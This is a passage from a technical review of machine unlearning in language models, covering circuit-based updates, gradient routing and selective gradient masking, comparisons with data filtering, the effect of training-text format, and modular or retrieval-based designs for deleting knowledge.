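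These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Both studies planted facts in known weights, but Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning, and the main comparison in *LACUNA* doesn't apply the oracle's method to an equally large set of wrong weights. The oracle's advantage could therefore come partly from its loss or from changing fewer weights. A relearning test on Lee and colleagues' two sets of vectors would help settle whether location itself affects relearning. For now, the evidence suggests that location matters little for suppressing an answer and probably more for keeping it suppressed. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise treats evidence about location as one input to choosing which weights to change, a choice that may need to be revised later.

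### Separate rules for separate modules

A method can also use localisation to decide how to update each module, rather than whether to update it. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that recommend films and books by answering "yes" or "no" to whether a user will like an item. It traces one circuit for the examples to forget and another for those to retain, each made up of the connected attention heads and feed-forward blocks that most affect the answer. CURE uses the forget gradient to update modules found only in the forget circuit, and the retain gradient for those found only in the retain circuit. For modules in both, it applies PCGrad's projection.

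The researchers removed 20% of the training interactions and compared the result with retraining. On GoodReads, a set of book ratings, GPT-2 Large was 70.6% accurate with CURE and 70.85% accurate with retraining. On film ratings with Llama-2-7B, CURE took about three hours, compared with about six and a half for projection over the whole model and about 37 for retraining. CURE also produced at least 55% fewer strongly conflicting gradient pairs than an earlier unlearning method for recommenders.

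Updating the forget-only modules can still harm retained knowledge. These modules are outside the retain circuit because their importance scores were low, but their retain gradients need not be zero, and CURE ignores those gradients. Chen and colleagues also don't report a comparison with randomly assigned modules, so the gain may come from the projection or from updating fewer modules, rather than from the way modules were assigned. The results are also for a recommender's yes-or-no answers, which are very different from factual recall.

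### Steering knowledge into reserved weights

Training normally spreads knowledge across the whole network, so a developer may do better to control where it goes from the start. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this during the backward pass, which computes gradients. The model processes every text as usual, but the method masks part of the gradient depending on the text, so each kind of text updates only its assigned part of the network. For unlearning, they add units to some layers, route the gradients from unwanted text to those units, and delete the units after training. A short round of training on retained text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

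The labels needn't be complete, as an experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the gradients for predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed there. They call this effect absorption. Once a region specialises in a subject, it also picks up related unlabelled material.

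Selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues used to create models with different amounts of entanglement, is a later version. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced it as SGTM. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer and sorts the training text into three groups:

| Training text | When the model reads it | Weights that it updates |
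|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights are active | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights |
| Labelled as safe | Reserved weights are set to zero | General weights only |

For unwanted text, SGTM computes the full gradient and then sets the part for the general weights to zero. The original gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients in earlier layers and still let unwanted text update some general weights. For safe text, SGTM switches off the reserved weights so that the general weights learn to work without them. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

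Unlabelled text follows the ordinary training rule, so confining its knowledge to the reserved units depends on absorption. Suppose a passage about cell division is missing its label. The reserved units have already learned to respond to biology, so they are active and receive much of the gradient. They also help predict the passage, which leaves a smaller error for the general weights to learn from. Shilov and colleagues measured gradient lengths relative to the size of the weights and found that unlabelled text of the unwanted kind updated the reserved weights more strongly. But the general weights received updates of similar length from both kinds of text, so gradient length can't fully explain absorption.

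The researchers measured how much knowledge leaks into the general weights by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the models' knowledge of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the largest model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are all tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

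### Comparison with data filtering

The obvious alternative is to leave the unwanted text out of training. Filtering is the better choice if the labels are perfect, because the model never sees the material and uses no capacity on it, but the model learns freely from any unwanted text that the filter misses. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English was wrongly labelled. SGTM generally removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did, except when the labels identified all the Spanish text, but it usually left the model slightly worse at English.

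They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table converts each final loss into a compute penalty, where 38% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The penalty should be high for biology and low for other subjects.

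| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology. It kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter. It also reduced general knowledge by an amount equivalent to losing 5% of the training computation (the paper also gives 6%). Filtering improved general knowledge because the same computation was used on fewer subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers a better trade-off than filtering because, at any given loss on related subjects, its loss on biology was higher.

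The knowledge SGTM deleted was also hard to restore. Fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text took 92 million biology tokens to bring the SGTM model back to an ordinary model's level on biology. Strict filtering also required 92 million, weak filtering 85 million, and RMU only 13 million. Part of SGTM's resistance came from its slightly weaker general performance. Compared with filtered models that had the same general loss, it was about as resistant as the weakly filtered one.

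All these results are measurements of loss on text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, and the experiments didn't measure reasoning. A 5% increase in average loss doesn't rule out a larger drop in a particular skill, such as arithmetic.

SGTM could also give a developer two models from one training run, one with the unwanted knowledge for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. This didn't work in the main configuration, because the model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the reserved region and let biology text also update some general weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. The penalty after deletion was 88%, so removal was somewhat weaker than in the main configuration.

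### How the training text affects later removal

Developers can make knowledge easier to remove by changing how the training text presents it, without reserving any weights. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts written in three ways. One version stated each fact in a single sentence, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." Another gave several paraphrases of each sentence. The third combined many facts about a person into one passage, also paraphrased several times. They then applied gradient ascent or task vector subtraction and compared how quickly the models lost the facts meant to be forgotten and those meant to be kept.

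Facts were easier to remove when the model had been trained on paraphrases rather than single sentences, including when the test used new wordings. They were also easier to recall before removal. In Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the right answer to an unseen wording was 0.47 after training on single sentences and 0.68 after training on paraphrases, so Wu and colleagues measured each decline relative to its starting point. A plausible explanation for the easier removal is that paraphrases teach the model one general way to retrieve the fact, which unlearning can disrupt for all wordings, whereas a single sentence ties the fact to particular words.

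Unlearning had trouble separating facts to forget from facts to keep when the two were mixed in the same passage. It worked better when each passage contained only one kind of fact, or kept the two kinds apart. The same difficulty arises in DUSK with documents that contain both shared and unique facts. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records could therefore make later deletions easier by keeping private details and general information in separate texts. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and few developers could reorganise a whole pretraining corpus in this way.

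### Layers that multiply two signals

The architecture may also influence how well a network separates its knowledge. In an ordinary linear layer, two examples interfere in proportion to the overlap of their inputs and of their error signals. A multiplicative layer computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry, giving the output $(Ua)\odot(Va)$. The second map acts as a set of gates, $c=Va$. For the weights in $U$, the inner product of the gradients from examples $i$ and $j$ is

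$$(a_i\cdot a_j)\sum_m \delta_{i,m}\,\delta_{j,m}\,c_{i,m}\,c_{j,m}$$

If no gate is open for both examples, every term is zero and their gradients in $U$ don't interfere, even if their inputs are nearly identical. So the layer can give two tasks separate weights without anyone assigning them. The protection is incomplete because training also changes $V$, and an update for one example can open a gate for the other.

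Multiplicative gating makes separation possible but doesn't ensure it. The Llama models use a form of gating in their feed-forward blocks, yet unlearning and editing still damage knowledge the models are meant to retain.

### Keeping facts in a separate memory

Some designs go further and give each part of the data its own module or model. In 2021, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues introduced DEMix, which has a separate feed-forward expert for each domain of text. With an expert switched off, the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on that expert's domain. The attention layers still learn from every domain, so they can retain some of the knowledge.

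SISA, from the same year, avoids this by training completely independent models on different portions of the data and combining their predictions. Deleting data then requires retraining only the affected models, and the result is exact. But this retraining still takes a lot of computation. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on film ratings, SISA took about a third as long as full retraining and four times as long as CURE. Each model also trains on only part of the data, which limits what it can learn.

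Memorization Sinks, which Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues proposed in 2025, reserves feed-forward units for memorising particular texts, whatever their subject. Shilov and colleagues tested a similar method on the Wikipedia task. It reduced general performance less than SGTM did, but its trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge was worse than that of SGTM or either filter. Separating memorised from general content could also have side effects, since rare facts and arithmetic both depended on low-curvature directions in OLMo-2.

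Facts can also sit outside the network altogether, in a store of text that the model searches when it runs. In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced a language model that looks up contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into its prediction:

$$p=\lambda\,p_{\text{store}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}$$

Deleting an entry removes its contribution to $p_{\text{store}}$ exactly and changes no weights, so it can't damage the network's reasoning. But if the network trained on the same text, $p_{\text{network}}$ may still reflect the fact. SILO, which Sewon Min and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore trains the network only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and keeps riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in the store.

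This arrangement relies on the network's ability to use facts that it reads but hasn't memorised. The K-FAC experiment on OLMo-2 gives some support for that, since open-book performance held up even though the model lost much of its closed-book recall. The same ability lets anyone who has the deleted text paste it into the prompt and have the model reason with it. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to share this weakness.

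### Choosing what to separate before training

Reserved weights and separate stores help only if the developer knows early enough what may have to be removed. Hazardous biology is a foreseeable category, and absorption means the labels needn't be complete. But a person's request to delete their address may come years after training, when their name already appears in thousands of unlabelled pages. Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military history and found a similar pattern, but each model had only one category to remove. Reserving weights for every person, book and company that might ask for deletion would divide the network into very small parts, and a text about several of these subjects would belong to more than one part.

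The knowledge to be removed must also be separable from the knowledge the model should keep. Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, because those subjects draw on biology. A model cannot lose its knowledge of biology and keep everything it learned about medicine from biology, however its weights are arranged.
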